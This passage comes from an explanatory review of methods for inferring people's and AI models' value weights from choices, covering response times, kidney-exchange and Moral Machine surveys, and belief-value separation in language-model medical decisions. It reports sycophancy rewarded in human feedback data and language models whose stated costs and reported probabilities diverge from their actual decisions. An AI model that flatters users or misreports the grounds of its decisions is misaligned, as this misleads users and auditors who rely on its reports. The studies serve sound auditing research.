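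In simulations, the error of the usual Bradley-Terry fit stopped shrinking as the sample grew, while the error of the new method, which uses response times, kept falling. The researchers also reanalyzed 13,793 choices by 98 people between a smaller reward today and a larger one after 1 to 365 days. They estimated each person's weights separately, averaged them, and tried to recover that average from anonymous subsamples. The cosine similarity between the estimated and target weights reached about 0.998 with response times (an angle of about 3.6°), while the Bradley-Terry fit leveled off at 0.993 to 0.994 (about 6.5°). The improvement is small, and the task had only two attributes and almost no text to read.

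Reading time is a serious problem for comparisons of chatbot replies, because even a constant delay before the evidence starts to build up would ruin the basic estimate of b. Echenique and colleagues derive a correction for a constant delay, but not for delays that vary between people. If b varies, their estimate approaches the lowest value in the population, which could belong to a few careless labelers. When b varies with something observable, such as the type of task, the analyst can estimate it separately for each group.

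### Learning from the order of response times

ResponseRank relies on a weaker assumption. Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025), in *ResponseRank*, assume only that faster answers indicate stronger preferences within a group of similar comparisons, such as those by one labeler. They rank the comparisons in each group from fastest to slowest and train the reward model to reproduce the ranking. If s₁ to s_k are the reward gaps between the chosen and rejected replies, the probability that the fastest comparison comes first is

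exp(s₁) / (exp(s₁) + … + exp(s_k) + 1)

The next factor leaves out s₁, and so on. The 1 represents a fixed gap of zero at the bottom of the ranking, which pushes the model to give the chosen replies higher rewards. With a single comparison, the formula reduces to Bradley-Terry.

In simulations, the method matched a standard reward model with 61% to 83% of the data. But response times didn't help on MultiPref, a real dataset with 227 crowdworkers. Kaufmann and colleagues suggest this is because the labelers also had to rate the strength of their preferences and justify them, which added to the recorded times. The labelers' ratings of preference strength raised the score on a separate benchmark by a statistically insignificant 0.6 percentage points.

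Using agreement among the four labelers who judged each pair worked better, raising the score by 3.0 points. But this method treats a 2–2 split as a sign of weak preference. If the labelers are split between two firm camps, it will misclassify their disagreement as indifference. The method can make a reward model more accurate without showing why people disagree.

The table compares the kinds of data by what they identify and what the analyst must assume.

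| Data | What it identifies | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| One anonymous forced choice per person | Average lean on each question | Reluctant people choose evenly |
| Repeated answers, with forced choices | Average lean and lasting disagreement | A person's two answers are independent; reluctant people choose evenly |
| Option to decline | Average lean and reluctance to choose | People decline only when they have no preference |
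| Separate options for ties and incomparable replies | Average lean and the share of each response | People use the options as intended |
| One choice among three replies per person | Distribution of weights | Logit noise; continuous attributes; weights unrelated to the replies; moments that don't grow too fast |
| Many varied pairs per person | Each person's weights, up to scale | Logit noise; stable weights; enough independent attribute differences |
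| Response times, with no specific model of noise | Sometimes, which reply has the higher average utility | Larger utility gaps give faster answers, in the same way for everyone |
| Response times with a drift-diffusion model | Average weights | Shared decision threshold; equal noise in the evidence; no reading time, or a constant one |
| Order of response times within groups | Order of preference strength | Faster answers mean stronger preferences within each group |

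## Studies that estimated people's value weights for use in AI

Several research groups have estimated the weights people give to moral considerations so that an AI system could act on them. The largest source of data is the Moral Machine, a website where visitors decided whether a self-driving car with failed brakes should stay on course and kill one group or swerve and kill another. The groups were drawn from twenty types of character, who differed in age, sex, fitness, social status and species. They could be passengers or pedestrians, and the pedestrians could be crossing on a red or green light. Each session had 13 dilemmas. *Using Machine Learning to Guide Cognitive Modeling* (2019) reports roughly forty million decisions from over two hundred countries.

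The survey's own researchers reported average marginal component effects, but Kim, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2018) fitted weights in *A Computational Model of Commonsense Moral Decision Making*. They counted the characters spared in each outcome and converted the counts into 18 features, such as "female", "old" and "doctor". Sparing a female doctor adds one to both "female" and "doctor". Utility is a weighted sum of the features, and the logit formula gives the probability of swerving. The model is hierarchical Bayesian, with each person's weights drawn from a normal distribution around the average for their group, such as a country.

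To test the model, Kim and colleagues took the first 13 answers from each of 10,000 visitors. They fitted the model to eight answers per person in samples of 4 to 128 people, then predicted the other five. Accuracy improved as they added people, and the model did better than versions that gave everyone the same weights or fitted each person separately. It also predicted near-even odds in the dilemmas that American visitors took longest to answer.

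Eight answers can't identify 18 weights because the rank condition fails, so the model pulls each visitor's weights strongly towards the group average. The group averages are estimated from far more data, but they describe only people who chose to visit the website. The model also estimates correlations between weights, such as those on infants and on pregnant women. These correlations may partly reflect differences in how consistently people choose.

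### Patient weights for a kidney exchange

In a kidney exchange, patients whose willing donors are medically incompatible with them swap donors. An algorithm finds the swaps, and it often has to choose between solutions that save equally many people. *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values* (Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues, 2020) estimated weights for breaking these ties. The researchers first asked 100 people which patient characteristics should count. They built eight patient profiles from the three most popular categories, combining two ages (30 or 70), two drinking habits before diagnosis (one drink a month or five a day) and two states of health (skin cancer in remission or no other major problem). Another 289 people then each judged all 28 pairs of profiles, giving 8,092 choices.

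The researchers fitted a Bradley-Terry model to the pooled choices twice, first with a separate score for each profile and then with a weight for each attribute. In log odds, the second version gives a weight of about 2.42 to being 30 instead of 70, 2.03 to light instead of heavy drinking, and 1.23 to having no cancer. (The published table appears to list this version's scores against the wrong profiles, because they multiply as the model requires only in a different order.) The age difference counted about 1.2 times as much as the drinking difference and twice as much as the cancer. These ratios apply only to the levels in the survey, and comparing patients aged 30 and 50 might have given age a smaller weight than drinking.

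Only nine of the 28 pairs involved a trade-off. In the other 19, one patient was at least as well placed as the other on every attribute. The estimates therefore depend partly on how often people picked the patient who seemed worse placed, and on the logit curve that converts those percentages into weights.

Freedman and colleagues warn against reading the scores as the value of a life. The top profile scores more than four times as high as the same patient with cancer in remission. That ratio gives the odds of choosing the first patient over the second, and it doesn't mean that saving the first is four times as important. In simulations of five years of matching, the weights nearly doubled the top profile's chance of a match relative to the bottom one's. Replacing the weights with evenly spaced numbers in the same order changed almost nothing, so a reliable ranking was enough for breaking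 ties.

One ranking for everybody hides disagreement, so Freedman (2020), in *Aligning with Heterogeneous Preferences for Kidney Exchange*, refitted the same data with a mixed logit. Her algorithm draws a new set of weights from the estimated distribution whenever a patient and donor join the pool. The median rank of the matched patients (1 is best, 8 worst) was 3.24, compared with 3.66 with the single set of scores and 4.06 with no priorities. But she measured rank by the same randomly drawn preferences her algorithm used, which gave it an advantage. The draws also include the logit error term, so if that term represents careless answers, the algorithm adds similar errors to its kidney allocations.

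### Latent classes as moral uncertainty

The philosopher William MacAskill has proposed that someone unsure which moral theory is right should rank actions by their average worth across theories, weighted by the person's credence in each theory. Martinho, Kroesen and Chorus (2021), in *Computer Says I Don't Know*, made this average possible to estimate by replacing the theories with latent classes of people and the credences with the classes' shares of the population.

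The data came from 99 Dutch car commuters, who said whether they supported or opposed each of 16 transport policies. Each policy raised or lowered vehicle tax by €300 a year, commuting time by 20 minutes a day, serious injuries by 100 a year and deaths by five a year. Everyone saw all 16 combinations, so the attributes varied independently. The table shows the weight each class gave to an improvement of that size in each attribute.

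| Class | Share | Lower tax | Less travel time | Fewer injuries | Fewer deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financially driven | 14% | 2.56 | 0.12 | 0.21 | 0.56 |
| Want it all | 65% | 0.97 | 0.33 | 1.92 | 1.41 |
| Efficient | 22% | 1.02 | 1.72 | 0.75 | 0.36 |

Dividing each class's weights by its tax weight removes the class's scale. Preventing five deaths a year was worth about €437 in annual tax per car owner to the largest class, €106 to the efficient class and €66 to the financially driven class. The weights behind the last two figures are not clearly different from zero. The largest class treated one death as equivalent to about 15 serious injuries.

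Some of these coefficients are doubtful measures of moral weights. The respondents would have paid the tax and sat in traffic themselves, so the weights on tax and time mix self-interest with concern for others. Two classes also had a large constant in favor of opposing any policy, which could reflect caution or distrust of the government as easily as a value. The number of classes is also uncertain. Adding a fourth still improved the model by the usual statistical criterion, but Martinho and colleagues stopped at three to keep the results interpretable.

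They then compared an AI system that used the three classes with one that used a single set of weights for everyone. The two chose differently in only 85 of 5,000 random pairs of policies. This is partly because an average of weighted sums is itself a weighted sum. The "morally uncertain" system therefore also acts on one set of weights, and its ratios happen to be close to those of the other system. Averaging also assumes that utilities are comparable between classes. A vote among the classes would avoid that assumption, but here the largest class would win every time.

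### What human feedback rewards

The same regression can estimate weights from the comparisons that developers use to train chatbots. An early example is *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), by Sharma and colleagues. They had GPT-4 compare 15,000 pairs of replies from Anthropic's helpfulness data on 23 features, such as truthfulness and friendliness, and fitted a Bayesian logistic regression to the labelers' choices. The regression correctly predicted about 71% of the choices held out from fitting. Agreement with the user's stated beliefs was among the strongest predictors.

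That coefficient is a value weight only if labelers responded to the agreement itself. Including truthfulness in the regression helps, but GPT-4's ratings of truthfulness contain errors, so the regression attributes some of the effect of truthfulness to features correlated with it. Suppose labelers care only about truthfulness, half the variation in the ratings is error, and actual truthfulness has a correlation of 0.5 with agreement. In a linear approximation, the regression then gives truthfulness 0.43 of its true weight and gives agreement 0.29 of that weight instead of zero.

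Replies that agree with the user can also have other features that labelers may like. Lamparth and colleagues, for example, found that such replies were brief. Coefficients on length, lists and jargon are the easiest to check, because researchers can test them with rewritten replies, as Bharadwaj and colleagues did. If a coefficient holds up in such an experiment, an analyst can treat it as a weight with more confidence. Without an experiment, it is safer to say that the feature predicts approval.

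### Giving a different answer the next day

All these studies questioned each person on one occasion. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) had 30 people in one study and 82 in another allocate kidneys in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six pairs of patients recurred in every session, with the order of the patients and their features shuffled. People departed from their own more common answer 10–18% of the time on controversial pairs, and about 1% of the time on the uncontroversial pairs in the second study. They could change an answer before it became final but did so in fewer than 2% of trials, so most reversals were probably not accidental clicks.

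A departure rate of 14% means that two answers from the same person differ about 24% of the time, since 2 × 0.86 × 0.14 = 0.24. Even so, most of the disagreement in this study was between people, who mostly had lasting views that conflicted. In one controversial pair, 53% of answers favored the first patient, so answers from two different people would differ about half the time. The published averages imply that two answers from one person differed only about 20% of the time.

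Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, repeated the exercise with patients described by eight features. They analyzed the 404 of 1,410 participants who completed at least three sessions, so the results exclude those least willing to continue. On average, people changed their answers to the repeated pairs 6–20% of the time, and more often when the pair involved more trade-offs or their fitted utilities for the two patients were close. The researchers conclude that the instability is more than random noise, but a logit model with fixed weights predicts the same pattern, because its choices are least consistent when the utilities are close.

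Other results are better evidence that some people's weights changed. Keswani and colleagues fitted a separate logistic model to each person's 60 answers in each session. A person's models were less similar the further apart the sessions were, although the correlation was weak (−0.12). Noise alone would make the models differ somewhat, but it wouldn't make them differ more as the gap between sessions grew. Prediction errors were 16 percentage points higher among the 153 people whose answers and fitted models were both unstable than among the 147 who were stable on both measures. In three of four tests, the unstable group's errors also grew with the number of questions since training.

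Many of the people whose answers were consistent relied on fewer features as the sessions went on. Their choices fit two explanations. They may have worked out what mattered to them, in which case an AI system should follow their later choices, or they may have been tired, in which case the earlier choices are the better guide.

### Reasoning that a weighted sum leaves out

For *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 members of the American public about how they would decide who should get a kidney. Ten used thresholds or other nonlinear rules. Some cared whether a patient had any children to support but not how many. Others counted time on the waiting list only once it reached five years, because they had learned that people on dialysis live five to ten years on average. Four people changed their opinions during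 the interview, and six were unsure of their judgments.

Separate coefficients for each level of a feature can capture a threshold, but rules that depend on how the two patients compare are harder to model. Several participants ignored a relevant feature when the difference between the patients was small, and some used a feature only to break ties. For example, someone might ignore a difference of less than five years in how long the patients would live with the kidney, and instead favor whoever has waited longer.

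| Patient | Years gained | Years waiting |
|---|---|---|
| X | 20 | 1 |
| Y | 17 | 2 |
| Z | 14 | 3 |

This person picks Y over X and Z over Y because the options in each pair differ by only three years gained. But they pick X over Z, because those two differ by six. No set of scores can reproduce these choices, however the analyst recodes the attributes. A respondent may also have no preference. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) offers an option to flip a coin and argues that indecision can be a sign of unresolved moral conflict.

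The usual reply is that a weighted sum can predict choices well without describing the reasoning behind them. The kidney exchange data support this. Freedman and colleagues' three attribute weights imply choice percentages within four points of those implied by their eight separate profile scores in all 28 pairs. That is a close match for a model with three parameters instead of seven (one of the eight scores is fixed). But these percentages describe a whole group, in which individuals' different rules partly cancel out, and each attribute had only two levels, so the data could not reveal a threshold.

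Judging how well a weighted sum predicts choices also requires comparing it with other models. *Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization* (2019) fits logit models to Moral Machine dilemmas and compares them with a flexible machine learning model trained on the same data. If the flexible model predicts an answer that the weighted sum misses, the miss is probably systematic rather than noise, and the researcher can look for the missing principle. A small gap between the two models may be acceptable for an algorithm that breaks ties, but it matters more if patients expect the system to decide for reasons they would accept. In the interviews, Keswani and colleagues distinguish this agreement in reasoning from agreement in judgments, and they consider agreement in reasoning potentially more important.

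### Language models as survey respondents

Surveys are expensive, so some researchers have language models answer instead of people. In *Digital Gatekeepers*, Mao and Zhao (2025) gave 10,000 pairs of fictional immigrants from a well-known American experiment to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, then fitted the same logit model to their choices and to the human ones. Most weights had the same sign as the human ones, but GPT-4's were often far more extreme. An earlier unauthorized entry lowered an applicant's chance of being chosen by 28.7 percentage points among people and 34.7 with GPT-3.5, while GPT-4 almost always rejected such applicants. A higher scale can't fully explain this, since it would enlarge every weight by the same factor, and GPT-4's preference for people fleeing persecution was only slightly stronger than the human one (15.6 points against 11.6).

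*Multi-dimensional Bias in Modeling Multi-dimensional Preferences* (Hung, Midha and colleagues, 2026) ran a broader test on six published conjoint studies. Five language models received each original respondent's demographic details and the profiles that respondent had seen. The models closely matched how often people chose each attribute level and usually got the direction of an attribute's effect right, but they were much less accurate about its size. The typical error in effect size often exceeded 5 percentage points, the median effect in a set of 15 highly cited conjoint experiments. Estimated differences between subgroups were less accurate still, and no model met the researchers' standard for matching individual choices. Switching models often changed the estimates by more than ordinary sampling error would.

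The published studies may have been in the models' training data, so Hung and colleagues regard the aggregate results as an upper bound for these models. They chose affordable models such as GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and stronger models may do better.

A small human sample can correct some of the error in a language model's simulated choices. In *Agentic Economic Modeling*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) had a language model answer a survey of online shoppers' choices among delivery options, and kept the human answers for only 10% of the data. On that part, they fitted a logistic regression that predicts a person's choice from the options' attributes and the language model's choice. They then used the regression to predict human choices in the other 90%, and estimated logit weights from the predictions. This lowered the average percentage error in the weights by 16.6 points compared with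 using the 10% human sample alone, while using the language model's choices without correction raised it by 0.1 points. The method assumes that people and the language model differ in the same way in both parts of the data, so a group missing from the human sample will probably be missing from the results too.

Prediction-powered inference, a related method that Zhang and colleagues describe, uses the human answers to measure the model's average error. Suppose a language model picks the more honest reply in 70% of 10,000 pairs. In a random sample of 500 of those pairs, the model picks it 72% of the time and people pick it 60% of the time. The model's error is 12 points, and subtracting that from 70% gives a corrected estimate of 58% for people. This removes the bias even if the model is poor, but it reduces the number of human labels needed only if the model's answers closely correlate with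 people's across pairs. If the two were unrelated, the corrected estimate would have a standard error of about 3.0 points, compared with 2.2 for the 500 human answers alone.

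## Separating what an agent values from what it believes

The estimates so far assume that the chooser knows each option's attributes. Raters may agree that reply A is 2 points more honest than reply B, but a labeler who misses a false statement in B may see a gap of only 1 point. If this labeler has Ruth's weights, 0.6 for honesty and 0.3 for kindness, A's utility advantage is 0.6 × 1 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.3, and they choose A 42.6% of the time. An analyst who uses the raters' scores and already has the right kindness weight will solve 2h − 0.9 = −0.3 for the honesty weight h and get 0.3. This is half the labeler's true weight, because the analyst has mistaken a missed falsehood for less concern about honesty.

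The same confusion arises whenever a choice has uncertain consequences. Suppose an AI model must decide whether to diagnose an illness. Let m be the cost of a missed case, f the cost of a false alarm, and p the model's belief that the patient is ill. A model's belief here means the probability that guides its decisions, whatever it reports when someone asks. Leaving the patient undiagnosed has an expected cost of p × m, and diagnosing has an expected cost of (1 − p) × f. Diagnosis is the better choice when the first cost is larger, so the decision switches at

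p* = f / (f + m), which means that m/f = (1 − p*) / p*

If a model starts to diagnose once its reported probability passes 0.20, the formula gives 0.80/0.20, so a missed case counts 4 times as much as a false alarm. If its real belief at that point is 0.33, the ratio is only about 2.

A single decision says even less. The model diagnoses whenever

ln(p/(1 − p)) + ln(m/f) > 0

Belief and value enter this condition as a sum, so a stronger belief in illness can always make up for a lower weight on missing it. The error is largest for rare illnesses, where small differences in probability change the ratio a lot. Moving the switch point from a probability of 0.10 to 0.05 raises the implied ratio from 9 to 19.

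### Uncertain cases with known probabilities

Laidlaw and Russell (2021), in *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning*, prove that an analyst can recover the ratio if both the analyst and the decision maker know the true probabilities, and that this requires uncertain cases. For example, a decision about whether to quarantine a traveler who has symptoms but hasn't been tested can show how someone weighs public health against freedom of movement. If a perfectly accurate test had come back negative, nobody would quarantine the traveler, however they weighed the two.

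The analyst needs more decisions when fewer cases fall near the threshold. If the probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1 and the decision maker never errs, 74 decisions are enough to locate the threshold to within 0.05 with 95% confidence. For a threshold of 0.20, the ratio could still be anywhere from 3 to 5.7. If only a tenth as many cases fall near the threshold, the analyst needs ten times as many decisions.

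Assuming that everyone knows the true probabilities separates values from beliefs, but only because the analyst has assumed the beliefs instead of measuring them. This may be reasonable for an experienced doctor who sees the same kind of patient every week, but it is much less reasonable for a language model whose medical knowledge the analyst wants to test.

### Asking for beliefs separately

Charles Manski, who devised the maximum score estimator, has long argued that economists should ask people for their subjective probabilities and combine the answers with choice data, instead of assuming what people expect. With p measured, the weights are again the only unknowns. The expected costs are weighted sums, with p and 1 − p as the attributes and m and f as the weights, so an analyst can estimate the weights with a logit model.

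Researchers who ask people for probabilities often pay them for accuracy. Under one common rule, a person who reports probability r receives 1 − (r − y)² dollars, where y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The expected payment is highest when r equals the probability the person believes, so people who want to maximize their expected payment have a reason to be truthful. It is hard to pay a language model credibly. In people, stating a belief can also influence the decision that follows. With a language model, the researcher can avoid this by asking for the probability and the decision in separate conversations.

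### Four medical tasks

*Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) applies this approach to four models from 2025: GPT-5 with high and with minimal reasoning, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 4 Scout. The tasks were to diagnose structural heart disease, diabetes, fever in children and colic in crying infants. The researchers drew the patients from two public datasets and two statistical models that clinicians specified.

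For each patient, the researchers asked a model for the probability of the condition. In a separate conversation, they asked whether it could make a decision and which diagnosis it would give if it had to. They treated a "no" on whether it could decide as deferring, which added a third cost, d. They fitted the three costs with a multinomial logit and reported only their ratios, because choices don't identify the scale.

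With three options, the model has two thresholds. If it always chooses the option with the lowest expected cost, it rules out the illness when p is below d/m and diagnoses it when p is above 1 − d/f. If m is 4, f is 1 and d is 0.3, the model rules out the illness below 7.5%, diagnoses it above 70%, and defers in between. Observing both thresholds would reveal the ratios d/m and d/f. With the same m and f, the model would never defer if d were above 0.8.

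The researchers also asked each model to state the three costs, first for the task in general and then for individual patients. They then checked how often each set of costs, combined with the reported probabilities, implied the decision the model had made.

| Model | Stated costs, general | Stated costs, per patient | Fitted costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 24.2% | 28.0% | 82.2% |
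| GPT-5, high reasoning | 58.0% | 57.9% | 74.6% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 54.8% | 60.4% | 61.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 41.2% | 32.4% | 73.1% |

Compared with the fitted costs, the stated costs often exaggerated how much worse a missed case was than a false alarm. An auditor who relied on the stated costs would therefore expect a more cautious model than the one making the decisions.

The comparison favors the fitted costs, however, because the researchers chose them to match the same decisions. For Llama, the fitted costs were barely better than the costs it stated for each patient. The researchers also asked the models what the relative costs "should be", which a model could answer sensibly without describing its own decisions. They defined deferral there as referring the patient for further testing, whereas in the decision prompt they only asked whether the model could decide.

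Some models deferred for almost every patient. In the diabetes task, the fitted costs matched 98.6% of the decisions of GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, while the model's general stated costs matched none. We would expect this if the model nearly always deferred and its stated costs never implied deferral. But predicting "defer" for every patient would then work just as well as the fitted costs, so the high match rate is weak evidence that the fitted ratio of missed-case cost to false-alarm cost is right.

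### Prompts that change the weights

Yamin and colleagues next told the models which costs to use and re-estimated the ratios from the new decisions. Most ratios moved in the right direction, but many stopped short of the target or overshot it, and some moved away. GPT-5 with high reasoning was the most likely to land near the target, defined as moving 80% to 120% of the distance to it on a logarithmic scale. DeepSeek-R1 was the most likely to move the wrong way. Developers who write the desired trade-off into a prompt should therefore measure the resulting trade-off.

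The researchers also tested whether the fitted costs could predict how much such a prompt would help. They simulated an agent with the model's reported beliefs and switched its costs from the fitted ones to the requested ones. The predicted improvements correlated at 0.56 with the actual ones. When they instead switched to the costs fitted after the prompt, the correlation rose to 0.91. That suggests the models mostly failed to adopt the requested costs fully, although the second prediction had an advantage because its costs were fitted to the decisions it was predicting.

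When the prompt included the patient's true probability of illness, the models became more decisive and the implied penalty for deferring rose, although supplying a probability should change only the belief. Predictions made by changing only the beliefs had a correlation of −0.26 with the actual improvements.

The models' implied costs also changed when the researchers added each model's own reported probability to the prompt. If those probabilities had already guided the decisions, repeating them would have added no information. Yamin and colleagues conclude that mentioning a probability changes a model's effective preferences. But the original decisions may instead have depended on beliefs that differed from the reported ones, in which case the baseline cost ratios are wrong. With the reported probability in the prompt, fitted costs matched 85% to 100% of decisions, which is consistent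 with either explanation.

### Biases that repeated questions miss

The researchers ran several checks for errors in the reported probabilities. Adding random noise that shifted the probabilities by about 10% on average changed the median cost ratio by at most 2.5%. Using the average of five reports instead of one changed it by less than 2%. Averaging is the more useful check because repeated answers to the same question typically differed by about 0.1. Near a threshold of 0.20, an error of that size could change an implied ratio from 4 to either 2.3 or 9.

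When the prompt asking for the probabilities also included a cost function, the ratio of missed-case to false-alarm costs changed by a median of 0.12 to 0.20 for three of the models and by 0.59 for Llama.

None of these checks can detect a bias that is the same in every report. Suppose a model's reported probabilities are always 13.3 percentage points below its real beliefs, and it gives a missed case a weight of 2 and a false alarm a weight of 1. If it can only say yes or no, and it believes the patient is sick with probability p, the utility of diagnosing minus that of not diagnosing is 2p − (1 − p) = 3p − 1. Substituting the reported probability r = p − 0.133 gives 3r − 0.6, which equals 2.4r − 0.6(1 − r). Weights of 2.4 and 0.6 therefore fit the reported probabilities as well as weights of 2 and 1 fit the real beliefs, and the analyst finds a ratio of 4 instead of 2. Averaging more reports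 reduces the noise in this estimate but not the bias. An option to defer can expose the bias only if the analyst assumes that deferring is equally bad for sick and healthy patients.

An earlier paper by the same group, *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026), tests reported beliefs without assuming how heavily the model weighs each kind of error. A reported probability should include all the information about the illness that the model uses in its decision, so among patients with the same reported probability, the decision should not help predict who is ill. Decisions should also shift consistently towards diagnosis as the reported probability rises. The models failed the first test to some degree, which means their decisions reflected information missing from their reports, but the discrepancies were small for the strongest models.

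A model whose reports are consistently biased passes both tests. If it reports 0.20 whenever it believes 0.33, and its reports rank patients in the same order as its beliefs do, then grouping patients by report gives the same groups as grouping them by belief. The tests can show that some agent with the reported beliefs would behave like the model, but that agent may value outcomes differently from the model.

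Combining many kinds of question doesn't fully solve this either. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) asked language models for probabilities, decisions and bets, using 16 questions about each of 500 cases in three domains, including kidney disease screening. They then inferred one hidden number for each case and used it to predict answers they had held back. For highly capable models, these predictions ranked 80% to 95% of pairs of cases correctly, which makes it useful to describe such models as having beliefs. But the statistical model sets the scale of the hidden number by assuming that stated probabilities are correct on average. Bets at known odds can check this assumption. If a language model takes a bet that is worth taking only when the chance of winning is above one third, but its inferred belief is 0.20, then either its stated probabilities are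 too low or it isn't following the payoffs.

*High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models* (2026) extends the method to emergency triage and newer models such as Claude Fable 5. In triage, a cost ratio of ten means sending patients to emergency care once the estimated probability that they need it passes about 9%. If the patients' outcomes are available, an analyst could calculate the ratio twice, first with the model's reported probabilities and then with the actual frequency of illness among similar patients. The gap between the two would show how much the conclusion depends on the assumed beliefs.

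### Values and mistakes

An agent with accurate beliefs can still choose badly. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) describes a person by a reward function, which represents what they want, and a planner, which turns any reward function into behavior. The planner includes all the person's biases and errors. An observer sees only the behavior and has to infer both parts.

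Any reward function fits any behavior, because the planner could ignore the reward and always produce that behavior. Someone who regularly picks the kinder reply may value kindness and choose well, dislike kindness and choose badly, or have no preference and follow a habit. Watching the person in more situations doesn't rule out these explanations. An AI system that acts on the inferred reward risks a large loss, because for any course of action, the loss under some reward function is at least half the worst possible.

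Ordinary choice models avoid this problem by assuming that higher utility makes an option more likely to be chosen. If the opposite were true, so that P(A) = 1/(1 + exp(d)), weights of −0.6 and −0.3 would fit Ruth's choices exactly as well as 0.6 and 0.3. The trade-off ratio would still be 2, but an assistant trained to satisfy the negative weights would try to be dishonest and unkind.

Scientists usually prefer the simplest theory that fits, and we might hope that this would rule out the strange explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description, and prove that three empty explanations are close to the simplest possible:

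- The person wants nothing, and the planner produces the observed behavior regardless.
- The person wants only to do exactly what they do, and the planner takes whatever action is most rewarding at that moment.
- The person wants to avoid doing exactly what they do, and the planner always takes the worst action.

Reversing both the planner and the reward in a sensible explanation also gives one of nearly the same length.

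Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that a sensible explanation would be much longer than these. They point out that human biases are intricate. For example, irrelevant digits from people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. But any program that reproduces human behavior has to reproduce these quirks too, and the shortest way to do so might be to represent the person's goals and biases. Always choosing the shortest program might then lead to the sensible explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann prove only that the alternatives are close in length, and which one is shortest can depend on the programming language.

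One solution is to add normative assumptions about what people want or what counts as a mistake, which behavior alone can't establish. People routinely judge that others have acted against their own interests, and they often agree, so they must already share some of these assumptions. An analyst of medical decisions might assume that a correct diagnosis is better than a wrong one, other things being equal. That rules out the explanation that doctors want wrong diagnoses and fail to get them, but it doesn't determine how much worse a missed case is than a false alarm.

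Knowing what kind of error a decision maker makes can be enough to recover how they weigh one bad outcome against another. Suppose a busy doctor ignores a heart tracing and goes by blood pressure and pulse. A patient has a 30% chance of a heart attack based on those two signs, but only 10% once the tracing is included. If the doctor treats this patient, an analyst who assumes the doctor used all the evidence will infer that the doctor considers missing a heart attack at least 9 times as bad as treating someone unnecessarily. Based on the evidence the doctor actually used, the ratio is at least 2.3. Laidlaw and Russell prove that if the analyst knows which information the decision maker ignored, recovering the ratio takes about as many observed decisions as it would with an ideal decision maker. If the analyst doesn't know, recovery is still possible under an extra smoothness condition, but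 the number of decisions needed grows with the inverse square of the allowed error.

A third approach is to measure an agent's errors when its goal is already known. *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues, 2026) did this with six small language models by telling them the penalty for each of the two possible mistakes. Given those penalties and a reported probability, only one decision is correct. When the models answered without reasoning first, between a quarter and half of their decisions contradicted the probability reported in the same answer. Mentioning penalties in the prompt also changed their reported probabilities by 0.16 to 0.24 more than random variation would explain. An analyst who estimated penalties from such decisions would mistake some of these errors for values.

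Fine-tuning on correct examples reduced both problems, but the models still made more errors when the payoffs came in an unfamiliar form, such as a bet instead of an insurance decision. Likewise, measuring an agent's errors in one task and correcting for them in another works only if the agent makes similar mistakes in both.

### Options the agent never considered

A choice reveals a preference only among the options that the agent considered. A chatbot that advises someone who can't pay the rent to take out a loan may never have generated the idea of applying to a charity. If so, an analyst who includes the charity among the options will wrongly infer that the chatbot gives little weight to avoiding debt.

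*Heterogeneous Choice Sets and Preferences* (Barseghyan, Coughlin and colleagues, 2021) shows what an analyst can learn from people's choices when the analyst knows only the minimum number of options each person considered. If there are five options and everyone considers at least three, the chosen option must be among the person's three favorites, because the person overlooked at most two. This usually leaves a range of possible weights. If people may have considered only one option, their choices reveal nothing about their preferences.

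Barseghyan and colleagues applied this method to the deductibles that households chose for car collision insurance. A household might ignore low deductibles because of their high premiums, or an insurance agent might not have offered some of them. Some earlier studies had inferred implausibly strong risk aversion from insurance choices. Barseghyan and colleagues could explain the choices with little risk aversion, and at least a quarter of households were effectively risk neutral. But for the model to fit the choices, more than three in four households must have considered only some of the deductibles.

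An analyst can show a language model the missing option and ask again. If the chatbot then recommends the charity, it left the charity out of its original advice because it hadn't considered it. This failure can still do harm, since users will often ask for advice without listing the options, but a developer would need to improve the chatbot's search for options, not its values.

### Choices with later consequences

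Many choices matter mainly for what happens afterwards. Suppose an assistant can tell a writer about a flaw now, which lowers its immediate utility by 0.9, in the hope that the story improves next month. If its choices show that telling has an overall advantage of 0.3 over not telling, the expected future benefit must be worth 1.2 today. That benefit is the product of the assistant's discount factor, the probability it assigns to the story improving, and the value it places on the improvement.

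| Discount factor | Expected chance of improvement | Value of improvement |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.6 | 2 |
| 0.6 | 1.0 | 2 |
| 0.6 | 0.5 | 4 |

All three rows give 1.2, so this choice can't distinguish them.

Longer sequences of choices have the same problem. Let P(a|s) be the probability that an agent takes action a in situation s, and let g be the discount factor. Pick any number W(s) for the value of being in each situation. If the agent's choices have logit noise, the reward

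R(s, a) = ln P(a|s) + W(s) − g × (expected W of the next situation)

reproduces the observed choices exactly. Adding back the discounted future leaves ln P(a|s) + W(s), and W(s) is the same for every action, so it cancels from the choice.

The economists Thierry Magnac and David Thesmar proved in 2002 that, to identify the utilities in such a model, an analyst has to know the expected consequences of each action and fix the discount factor, the distribution of the noise, and the utility of one reference action in every situation. The analyst can't check these assumptions from the choices alone. To learn the discount factor as well, the analyst needs something that changes an action's future consequences without changing its immediate utility.

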